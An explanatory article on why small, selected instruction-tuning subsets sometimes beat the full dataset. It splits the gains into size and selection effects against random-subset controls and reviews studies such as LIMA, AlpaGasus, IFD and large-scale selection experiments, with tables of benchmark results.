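# Why Small Fine-Tuning Subsets Can Beat the Full Dataset

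## Fine-tuning sets, subsets and what counts as a win

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across a very large and broad body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller dataset so that it follows instructions, declines some requests or handles a specialized field. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for current reasoning models as pretraining, "mid-training" on curated text, and then post-training, which typically starts with supervised fine-tuning and continues with reinforcement learning.

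Fine-tuning datasets range from about a thousand examples to several million. Researchers have often reported that a model fine-tuned on a small selected part of a dataset outscores the same model fine-tuned on all of it. This is surprising because each new example carries some new information, so statistical intuition favours larger datasets. LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, is the best-known argument that a small set can be enough. A subset can win for several possible reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. Developers should discard examples that are wrong, but if the test merely happened to favour the examples that were kept, discarding the rest may do harm that no one has measured.

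### Two kinds of training data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a prompt x and a target response y. Training minimizes the loss −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t), which sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each target token y_t, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. The sum usually excludes prompt tokens. The loss has no term for the quality of the target, so training raises the probability of a wrong answer in the same way as a right one.

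Preference data instead consists of prompts with two responses each, where a person or another model has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The older way to use these pairs starts with a reward model, a separate network that gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It is trained using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

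Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. The best solution to the penalised problem has a known form: it is the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation around and the reward becomes β times the log of the ratio between new and old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What is left, for one pair, is this loss:

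L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here, x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen ("winning") response and y_l is the rejected ("losing") one. π_θ is the model being trained, θ is its adjustable weights, and π_ref is the frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts. β sets how strongly the underlying objective penalises the model for departing from the reference. Training minimises the average of L over all pairs, which raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

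The gradient of this loss weights each pair by how far the model's current preference differs from the label. At the first step π_θ and π_ref are identical, so every pair has a weight of one half. During training, the weight shrinks for pairs that the model already orders as labelled and grows for those it orders the other way. A pair with accidentally swapped labels can therefore end up with a large weight because the model has learned the right preference from the other pairs.

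### Scores and judges

Some tests, such as multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, have answers that a program can check, and the score is accuracy. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers commonly use a judge model, a language model that grades a response or picks the better of two. A model's win rate is the share of test prompts on which the judge prefers its response to another model's.

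AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tested model and a fixed baseline (GPT-4 Turbo at the time) both answer each instruction. A judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

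LLM judges can be biased, though. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes position bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. It also raises the possibility that judges favour their own output. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that judge biases can still distort model rankings and that verbosity bias differs between model families.

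Length alone can change a win rate substantially. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 version to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons, compared with 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions to get the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate the model would have had with answers as long as the baseline's. This measure gave 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one. The correction does not adjust for other features the judge may favor, such as a confident tone or a tidy list.

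### Splitting the gain

The full dataset, or pool, is D. A selector is whatever decides which examples to keep, such as a formula, a model or a person, and the examples it keeps form a subset S. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the best selector as the one whose subset gets the highest value on a chosen evaluation metric. This definition is reasonable, but it makes "good data" mean "data that does well on this metric", so which subset counts as best depends on the metric chosen.

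The usual experiment is to train one copy of a model on the subset S and another on the full dataset D, then compare them. *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross*, a review by Liu, Ke and colleagues (2024), treats this as the standard design. Its table of baselines for each selection method has one column for the full-data model and one for other models, but none for a random subset.

The missing column matters because S differs from D in two ways at once: it is smaller, and someone chose it. Let R be a random subset of D, the same size as S, on which a model trains in the same way. Write E(S) for the score, on evaluation E, of the model trained on S, and likewise for the others. Then

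E(S) − E(D) = [E(R) − E(D)] + [E(S) − E(R)]

The left side is the net gain. The first bracket is the size effect, the change from having fewer examples, regardless of which examples they are. The second is the selection effect, the change from having these particular examples rather than others.

Suppose the full-data model scores 50 and the selected-subset model scores 54. If the random-subset model scores 53, three of the four points came from shrinking the dataset and one came from the selector. If it scores 46, shrinking the dataset lowered the score by four points and the selector raised it by eight. In both cases, the small subset beats the full dataset by four points, so we can't distinguish them without the random-subset score, however carefully we measure the other two. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls its same-size random subset "a control we should have run first".

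In the formula, E(R) should be an average over several random draws, because a single draw can be lucky or unlucky. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), for example, averages its random baseline over three runs and redraws the subset each time. The three scores must also be on the same scale, such as accuracy or win rate against a fixed baseline. A head-to-head win rate of S's model over D's model doesn't work because it doesn't give each model a separate score to subtract.

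R is useful because it keeps the pool's proportions, on average. If 8% of the pool has wrong answers, so will about 8% of R, and the same goes for topics, response lengths and refusals. Any gain from changing the mix must therefore appear mainly in the selection effect. But R has fewer examples of each kind. If the pool has 200 refusals, a random 5% subset will have about ten, and if ten are too few to teach the behaviour, part of that loss is due to size.

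### Equal epochs and equal steps

"Trained in the same way" can mean trained for the same number of epochs or for the same number of steps. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A step is one update of the model's weights, computed from one batch of examples. The number of steps is the number of epochs times the number of examples, divided by the batch size. With batches of 100, two epochs take 1,000 steps on a pool of 50,000 examples but only 100 steps on a subset of 5,000. The subset would need 20 epochs to reach 1,000 steps.

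With the same number of epochs, the smaller set therefore gives the model a tenth as many updates, and the model usually stays closer to where it started. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) measured this distance on Meta's open Llama 2 7B chat model by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts what the original would have predicted. The distance grew as a power law in the number of updates. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), however, the gap between fine-tuned and pretrained models first narrowed and then widened as the amount of data increased.

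Staying close to the original model can be an advantage. If training on the full pool went on long enough to damage abilities that the test measures, any small subset, even a random one, will look good when trained for the same number of epochs. But then the developer could have had the same benefit by stopping the full-data run earlier, so the result is not a reason to discard data.

Equal steps remove this difference, but a model trained on the subset now sees each example 20 times, while one trained on the full pool sees each example twice. The comparison therefore mixes less variety with more repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues fix the total number of updates, which they call the update budget, because they want to study repetition. Neither protocol is neutral. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), which deals with image classifiers, points out that equal epochs give the pruned model both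 less data and fewer iterations. It defines a "matched iterations factor" that runs from 0 (equal epochs) to 1 (equal steps). *Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility* (2026) covers equal epochs and equal steps in one table, under the names "Proportional Steps" and "Fixed Compute".

The choice of protocol mostly affects the size effect. S and R contain the same number of examples, so they get the same number of steps under either protocol. They may still differ in tokens, because a selector that tends to pick long responses trains its model on more text at every step. *DataFlex-RL* (2026), a platform for comparing data policies in reinforcement learning, therefore distinguishes two controls. "Matched random" keeps the same amount of data but picks it at random, while "matched update tokens" extends training until the run has used at least as many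 update tokens as the baseline.

### What could produce the gain

One explanation is that the selector removed wrong labels. In SFT, a wrong label is an incorrect response used as the target; in preference data, it is a pair whose better response is marked "rejected". Both losses push the model toward the mistake, so a subset with fewer mistakes should teach more per example and perhaps more in total. Many selectors are described as choosing data for quality, which suggests this explanation, but Wu (2026) notes in *Data Optimization for LLMs* that the field has no agreed definition of data quality, even though most studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) also separate noise in preference data from heterogeneity, meaning real differences of taste between annotators. A pair that goes against the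 majority may reflect such a difference rather than an error.

Another possibility is that the selector left the share of errors unchanged but shifted the data's topics, formats or style closer to what the evaluation contains or rewards. Sometimes this is deliberate. LESS, a selection method that Liu, Ke and colleagues review, picks training examples whose gradients resemble those of sample items from a target task. The shift can also go unnoticed, for example when a selector tends to pick long, detailed responses and the judge scoring the outcome tends to rate such responses higher. In either case the gain on the test is real, but how much of it carries over to other uses is uncertain, and the discarded examples may have been sound.

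The remaining explanation concerns safety examples, which show the model how to respond to a harmful or sensitive request, often by refusing. They can be a small part of a pool, and a selector might rank them low for reasons unrelated to their purpose. Many refusals are short and similar, so selecting by length, difficulty or novelty could discard most of them. A model trained without them may comply with more harmful requests, which would raise its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests with which it complies. A test of mathematics or general helpfulness contains few or no such requests, so its score would not reflect the increase.

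A subset may score higher because wrong labels were removed or because it more closely resembles the test. Losing safety examples is mainly a harm that the test may miss. It raises the score only where the test scores compliance higher, as when a judge marks down a model for declining a borderline request. It can therefore occur alongside either of the other changes. A subset could leave out the pool's worst errors and most of its refusals, and a helpfulness benchmark would show only the improvement.

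Redundancy is a competing explanation to all of them. Wu counts as redundant both near-duplicate text and examples that training does not need even after the duplicates are removed. If much of a pool is redundant, a small subset loses little, and a random subset may do about as well as a selected one. Redundancy alone would explain why a subset ties with the full pool, but not why it wins. A win requires something more, such as damage from the extra training steps on the full pool, or duplicates so numerous that they crowd out everything else.

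Difficulty is the rival explanation most easily confused with label noise. A correct example that is too hard for a given model to learn from will have a high loss, as wrong answers often do. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, separate the two in a mathematical model of data curation. One of their selection rules keeps or drops an example based only on its input's distance from a decision boundary, which represents how easy it is. The other also requires the label to match that of an imperfect oracle. Real selectors rarely separate difficulty from label correctness this cleanly. It is also not obvious whether hard or easy examples do more harm, since Wu counts data that is too easy among the defects of fine-tuning sets.

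## How instruction examples are chosen and what the subsets achieved

Methods for selecting instruction data differ mainly in the information they use from each example. A person can read the example, a strong model can grade it, or a script can compute how well a model predicts its response or simply count tokens. Unlike the gradient-based method LESS, none of these approaches needs sample items from a target task.

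### Choosing by hand

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, provided that the prompts vary and the answers share a style.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a training set of exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. Four hundred came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The authors wrote the other 200. The set includes 13 harmful or sensitive prompts with partial or full refusals.

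Much of this "hand-picked" set was selected by rules. The Stack Exchange examples were the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, each paired with its top answer if that answer scored at least 10. Answers were excluded if they were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The votes check quality, but the other rules mostly set length and tone.

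The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the set to produce LIMA, then tested it on 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of authors who had been in contact with the first. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with one from each of five other models. They tended to prefer LIMA to a 65B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with responses by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They also rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and Bard's 58% of the time.

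LIMA's examples did not come from Alpaca, so comparing the two does not show a subset beating the pool it was drawn from. The datasets differ in source, writers and style as well as size. The comparison also does not show whether anyone could find a thousand equally good examples within a given pool.

LIMA's smaller experiments are more useful here. They compare 7B models trained on different datasets, using ChatGPT to grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, filtered Stack Exchange data did better than wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. LIMA presents this as evidence for diversity, but acknowledges that the two sources differ in other ways. Filtered Stack Exchange data also beat unfiltered data from the same sites by half a point. The filter used style rules as well as votes, so the gain can't all be credited to correctness. Increasing the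 amount of filtered data up to 16-fold left the score roughly flat. That fits redundancy, since the extra good examples added little but did no visible harm.

LIMA's training set initially had no multi-turn conversations. When Zhou and colleagues added 30, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. A selector that dropped 30 such examples from a large pool could presumably do comparable damage.

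### A model's rating and a threshold

Hand curation is slow, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, gave the job to ChatGPT. Their selector works in three steps:

1. ChatGPT receives an instruction, any accompanying input, and the response.
2. It rates the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5 and explains the rating.
3. A script keeps the example if the rating is at least 4.5.

This selection method kept 9,229 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples. LLaMA models with 7B and 13B parameters were then fine-tuned on the subset with Alpaca's training script. The number of epochs stayed the same, so these models got fewer than a fifth as many updates as models trained on the full dataset. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes instead of 80.

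GPT-4 compared the subset and full-data models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets, judging each pair in both orders. The subset model won more often than it lost on all four sets, at both model sizes. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people compared the 13B models' answers to 160 prompts, and their majority votes gave the subset model 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses.

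The gain may not come simply from ChatGPT finding and removing wrong answers. At a threshold of 4.0, the filter keeps about 39,000 examples, and the resulting model beat the full-data model on two test sets but showed no advantage on the other two. Ratings are in half-point steps, so about 13,000 examples scored below 4 and about 30,000 scored exactly 4. Dropping those below 4 barely helped, and the consistent gain appeared only after the filter also dropped those that scored exactly 4.

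Although the prompt asked about accuracy, the 4.5 threshold removed some answers for lack of detail as well as for errors. In one published sample, ChatGPT gave a 4 to a paragraph comparing commercial and investment banks, which it described as mostly accurate but in need of more detail. Clear failures scored much lower, with a 2 for an empty response and for one that classified a banana with the words "Animal: No, it's a vegetable". Short answers could still pass, since ChatGPT gave a 5 to "Good luck" as a translation of "Bonne chance".

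The 9,229 selected examples were not redundant. In tests on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 of them, performance rose with subset size. Training on about 6,000 was enough to match training on the full Alpaca dataset.

#### The missing coding examples

One of the four test sets, WizardLM's, sorts its prompts into 29 skills. The 7B subset model did at least as well as the full-data model on 22 of them and had no advantage on the other seven, which included code generation. To find out why, Chen and colleagues searched the data for the names of four programming languages. They found 718 coding examples in the pool and 85 in the subset, so the filter had removed 88.16% of them, compared with 82.25% of all examples.

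If the selector had kept coding examples at the average rate, about 127 of the 718 would have survived, instead of 85. Most of the drop therefore came from shrinking the dataset, and only about 42 of the lost examples were lost because the selector rejected code more often than other examples. The paper concludes that coding ended up weaker than other skills and that selection should keep categories in balance. That is plausible, but it was not tested by putting the coding examples back and retraining. The paper's benchmark results also point slightly the other way. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions and runs them, the 7B subset model scored 12.20 and the full-data model 11.69. That gap is smaller than one of the test's 164 problems, which is too small to show that coding improved, but HumanEval did not detect a loss.

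*CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) cites the coding result as a reason to repair weak examples instead of discarding them. Language experts found deficiencies in 46.8% of 6,000 Alpaca pairs, using criteria that ranged from factual correctness to warmth of tone. The researchers then trained a model on the experts' rewrites and used it to revise the pool. Fine-tuning on the whole revised set gave higher win rates than other versions of Alpaca did, so better data helped without reducing the number of examples.

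### The AlpaGasus gain, split in two

Chen and colleagues also tested all three 7B models on benchmarks with fixed answers. Comparing the three models' scores can separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of selection. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and DROP consists of questions about passages that often require counting or arithmetic.

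| Test | Full pool | Random 9k | Selected 9k | Size effect | Selection effect | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.86 | 36.93 | 38.78 | −3.93 | +1.85 | −2.08 |
| BBH | 33.01 | 31.89 | 33.76 | −1.12 | +1.87 | +0.75 |
| DROP | 25.87 | 25.88 | 26.03 | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| HumanEval | 11.69 | 11.59 | 12.20 | −0.10 | +0.61 | +0.51 |

The subset scores higher than the full dataset on BBH and lower on MMLU, even though the selector helped by almost the same amount on both. The results differ because having fewer examples lowered the score by 3.93 points on MMLU but only 1.12 on BBH. The net differences are therefore not evidence that the selector picked good reasoning data and poor knowledge data. The 13B models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a net loss of 1.77 points on MMLU and a net gain of 0.25 on BBH.

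These differences are small, and the table does not show how much scores vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a model three times on the same Greek reasoning data, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Those were different models on a different task, so the spread does not apply directly here, but it is a reason not to rely on a gain of 0.75. The selection effect is positive in all eight comparisons (four tests at two model sizes), which is somewhat reassuring, although the four tests at each size share the same trained models and so are not independent.

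### Perplexity and instruction-following difficulty

Examples can also be chosen by how well a model already predicts the response, which is easier to obtain than a rating. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when the model predicts the response poorly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, argued that raw loss mixes up two things. A response can be hard to predict because the instruction is hard to follow, or because the text itself is unusual whatever the instruction. They therefore divide one loss by another:

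IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the ratio L(A | Q) / L(A), where L(A | Q) is the average loss per token on answer A when the model is given the instruction Q, and L(A) is the loss on the same answer without it. Suppose an answer has a loss of 2.0 without the instruction. If the instruction lowers the loss to 1.2, the IFD is 0.6 and the instruction helps a great deal. If the loss only falls to 1.9, the IFD is 0.95.

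The selection method first groups the pool's instructions into 100 clusters by similarity and trains the model for one epoch on ten examples from each, to give it a basic ability to follow instructions. It then computes the IFD of every example in the pool and discards those above 1, where seeing the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together. From the rest, it keeps the top 5% or 10%. The cut-off at 1 should remove many answers to the wrong question, but it has no obvious way to detect false answers that are fluent and on topic.

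A LLaMA 7B model trained on 5% of Alpaca had an AlpacaEval win rate of 34.74, compared with 26.46 for the model trained on the full dataset. (This older version of the benchmark compared answers with those of text-davinci-003.) People preferred the subset model on 49 of 100 prompts and the full-data model on 26. But the subset model scored lower on MMLU, at 36.51 against 41.73. With Llama 2, the MMLU loss was smaller at 7B, and at 13B the subset model scored 1.6 points higher than the full-data model. The method was less effective on WizardLM's training set of 70,000 examples, which ChatGPT had helped to make more complex. There, the 10% subset scored 61.44 on AlpacaEval and the full set 61.99.

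The kinds of instructions the score selects help explain the gap between AlpacaEval and MMLU. Li and colleagues found that the most common verb-noun pairs in the instructions were "write story", "generate story" and "generate list" at the top of the ranking, and "rewrite sentence", "edit sentence" and "change sentence" at the bottom. An instruction to edit a sentence contains most of the answer, so it makes sense that its IFD would be low. A high-IFD subset is therefore mostly open-ended writing, and its answers may or may not be more correct than the pool's.

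A model trained on examples chosen for high plain loss, L(A | Q), alone did significantly worse than the full-data model. Models trained on random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% of the data also did worse than the full-data model, and those trained on low-IFD subsets did worst of all.

#### How quickly the model learns an example

Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, look at the change in perplexity during training instead of its level. Their learning percentage for the first epoch is

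LP(1) = (P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ − Pₙ)

where P₀ is an example's perplexity before training, P₁ after one epoch and Pₙ at the end. A value of 0.9 means that 90% of the improvement came in the first epoch, which the authors treat as a sign of an easy example. They group the pool into clusters by topic (about 1,000 for Alpaca) and keep the examples with the lowest values in each.

GPT-3.5 then compared models trained on the selected data with models trained on all of it. Llama 2 7B won 57.6% of the comparisons with 3% of Alpaca and 56.5% with 33%. The smaller OPT 2.7B won only 47.1% with 3% but 54.9% with 33%. In a test on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, the third of the data with the highest values, supposedly the easiest, did worse than a random third for every model. A 350-million-parameter model could also choose data for a 13B model, though this lowered the win rate by 1.4 points.

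Two differences between the methods might explain why keeping slow-to-learn examples worked for Mekala and colleagues when keeping high-loss examples failed for Li and colleagues. The learning percentage compares an example's perplexity only with that same example's later perplexity, so strange text does not automatically rank as hard. Choosing within clusters also keeps the mix of topics close to the pool's, whereas ranking the whole pool by loss does not. Neither study tested these explanations separately, and neither score directly distinguishes a difficult correct answer from a mistake.

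### Response length

The simplest selection method keeps the examples with the longest responses. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat models trained on full Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highest, and on LIMA's 1,000 examples. It won 46.3% of comparisons against the LIMA-trained model and lost 28.3%, but judges tend to rate longer answers higher, which makes these wins harder to interpret.

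ChatGPT had scored most of these long examples at only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them. The two selection methods pick subsets of the same pool that barely overlap, yet judges have preferred models trained on either subset to models trained on the whole pool. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a pool contains one set of good examples that every sound method will find. The two methods might select for different strengths, or it might be fairly easy to beat full Alpaca in judged comparisons.

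Whether the longest or the highest-rated examples work better also depends on the dataset they are chosen from. Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples had a win rate of 3.16% on the newer AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 2.69% for the 1,000 highest-rated and 2.74% for the full set. When Zhao and colleagues used Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 more complex examples, the highest-rated did best at 4.32%, followed by the longest at 4.09% and the full set at 3.44%.

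### Newer models and larger pools

Most of these results involve Alpaca and models from 2023 or earlier. Subsets can still win in more recent work, but again only on some tests. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10% subsets of two older datasets. They chose the subsets with IFD, a method of their own and three others, including DEITA, which combines model ratings of complexity and quality with a rule against near-duplicates. In head-to-head judging, every model trained on a subset beat the model trained on the full dataset. But on the WizardLM data, the full-data model scored best on BBH, the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K (55.42, against 50.22 to 52.84 for the subsets) and length-controlled AlpacaEval.

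In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on only 100 Alpaca examples and beat full-dataset training by 1.59 points on a score that combines an AlpacaEval-based win rate with fixed-answer benchmarks. Training on the full dataset still gave better results on the benchmarks alone.

At the larger end of the scale, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) tests selectors on a pool of two million examples, using Ling-mini-2.0. Averaged over four benchmarks, training on the best selector's subsets beat training on the full pool by 0.71 points with 70,000 examples and by 0.61 with 100,000. Another selector, RDS+, scored 1.36 and 1.54 points below the best one, so it was worse than the full pool at both sizes.

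The most informative recent comparison includes a random control. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, selected 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tulu 3, a large open instruction set. Their selector combines several of the older ideas:

- A network converts each conversation into a short list of active "concepts", learned from the pool without labels.
- The selector adds examples step by step, with less credit for a concept the more often the subset already covers it.
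- DEITA's quality rating gives better-rated examples more weight.
- Quotas control how many examples come from each range of lengths, because the quality rating favours short ones.

The experiments trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes for three epochs. The paper reports one average over six tests that a program can score and another over three tests that use a judge. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's scores.

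| Model and tests | Full pool | Random 50k | Selected 50k | Size effect | Selection effect | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, program-scored | 63.02 | 61.52 | 63.19 | −1.50 | +1.67 | +0.17 |
| 1.7B, judged | 26.33 | 25.13 | 29.42 | −1.20 | +4.29 | +3.09 |
| 4B, program-scored | 77.97 | 76.35 | 77.35 | −1.62 | +1.00 | −0.62 |
| 4B, judged | 36.32 | 34.73 | 39.00 | −1.59 | +4.27 | +2.68 |
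| 8B, program-scored | 80.03 | 75.75 | 80.26 | −4.28 | +4.51 | +0.23 |
| 8B, judged | 33.00 | 38.91 | 42.96 | +5.91 | +4.05 | +9.96 |

On the program-scored tests, selection roughly makes up for the loss from using less data, so the subset and the full dataset nearly tie at every size. The subset clearly wins on the judged tests, where selection adds a little over four points for all three models.

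The 8B results need more caution because they come from single runs, two of which look odd. The random-subset model scored 70.43 on GSM8K, while every other 50,000-example subset scored at least 80. If that run was poor, it makes the size effect look too negative and the selection effect too large by the same amount. The full-data model scored only 5.87 on MT-Bench, a judged test of two-turn conversations marked out of 10, while the 4B full-data model scored 7.10. This test accounts for about five of the six points in the positive size effect on judged tests. Three epochs on 939,000 examples may have damaged the model's conversation, or the run may have gone badly. Cui and colleagues repeated some training with three seeds, and their selector's lead at 8B over MIG, the closest rival, was 0.62 points in those runs, down from 0.98 in the single run.

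## Why random subsets often do as well

A random subset can come close to the full dataset when many of the pool's examples teach the same thing. Suppose a pool of one million examples teaches 1,000 skills, with 1,000 examples of each, and a model needs five examples to learn a skill. A random draw of 10,000 has ten examples of each skill on average. About 3% of the skills get fewer than five, so the model fails to learn them, and a perfect selector could improve on the random draw only by that 3%. If a selected subset of 10,000 matches the full pool, very little of that result is due to the selection, because a random 10,000 would have done almost as well.

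Redundancy can differ between skills, though. A skill with only 100 examples in this pool would appear about once in the same draw, and the model would almost never learn it. Dataset size can therefore have almost no effect on one test and a large effect on another.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports what looks like almost complete redundancy. A Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters scored 69.5 on a Greek reasoning test after training on all 62,562 reasoning examples. It scored the same after training on the quarter with the most backtracking and checking, and 69.0 after training on a random quarter. The researchers had predicted that the selected quarter would win by more than two points. But scores vary so much between seeds that the researchers estimate it would take about 40 runs of each kind to detect a difference of 3.2 points. With one run each, they could easily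 have missed a real effect of two or three points.

### Six selectors against five random draws

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared six selectors with random selection, using subsets of 10,000 examples from each of two large pools. They repeated the random draw five times. One pool, OpenHermes 2.5, has about a million examples from 16 sources, most of them written by models. The other, the English part of WildChat, has about 440,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The selectors included IFD, LESS and plain loss, as well as DiverseEvol and ZIP, which are designed to choose varied examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on every subset and averaged their scores on five automatically scored benchmarks.

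That makes 24 comparisons between a selector and the random draws. The selected subset scored below the worst random draw in ten of them and within the range of the random draws in nine. In the other five it beat the best random draw, always by less than a point.

Xia and colleagues report that no selector was significantly better than random, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their test pools scores from different benchmarks, and scores vary far more between benchmarks than between selectors. Comparing average scores wouldn't have helped much, since a single run has a one-in-six chance of beating five equally good alternatives. The stronger evidence is that selected subsets scored below the random range twice as often as above it.

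The pools were not fully redundant. The full-data model outscored all 20 random draws and 23 of the 24 selected subsets, and the remaining subset beat it by 0.01. The gap was largest for Llama 3 on OpenHermes, where the full-data model averaged 57.17 and the random draws about 53. Nearly two-thirds of that gap came from GSM8K, a mathematics test on which the full-data model scored 73.24 and no random draw reached 60.

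Xia and colleagues did better with a simple rule that grouped each pool into clusters of similar examples and chose by length within each cluster. For Llama 3, these subsets beat every random draw from both pools, and the WildChat subset also beat the full data, by 55.51 to 54.58. No judge was involved, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain this. For Qwen2, subsets chosen by the same rule scored within the range of the random draws.

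### A different dataset or benchmark

A selector that beats random selection in one setting may not in another. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested this with four selectors: ChatGPT ratings, response length, IFD and DEITA. They used them to choose subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000, and trained LLaMA 7B on each subset. They drew the random control three times.

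On length-controlled AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random selection in every setting. On Dolly, IFD was the best selector with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a trial at the smaller size would have led a developer to choose the worst method for the larger one. Results also depended on the benchmark. AlpacaEval scores had little or no correlation with scores on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit. On LLMBar, which asks the model to pick the response that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat every subset, selected or random.

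Another control by Diddee and Ippolito suggests that redundancy alone doesn't explain why random subsets do well. They removed every example that any selector had chosen in its top 10,000, then drew random subsets from the rest. Models trained on these subsets did worse than the others in most tests. The selectors were evidently finding useful examples, but an ordinary random draw also contained enough of them to be competitive.

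Selection also costs money. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring the Alpaca dataset cost about $34 with DEITA and $111 with IFD, while fine-tuning on all of it cost about $16.

A random subset can even beat the full dataset. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and averaged its scores on seven fixed-answer benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the full dataset lowered the model's score from 47.37 to 46.19, while fine-tuning on a small random subset raised it to 47.90. The subset with the highest ChatGPT ratings scored 48.11, which is 1.92 points above the full dataset. Using less data (the size effect) accounts for 1.71 of those points, and choosing examples by rating instead of at random (the selection effect) accounts for only 0.21. The selection effect was larger, at 2.00 points, for the subset with the longest responses.

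### Pools of millions

The largest comparison, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, uses a pool of 5.8 million examples, which is the data for the open instruction-tuned model Tülu 2 before its developers cut it down. The researchers first chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, once from a random 200,000 examples in the pool and once from the whole pool. They then chose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. Each score is Llama 2 7B's average over the tasks.

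| Selector | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
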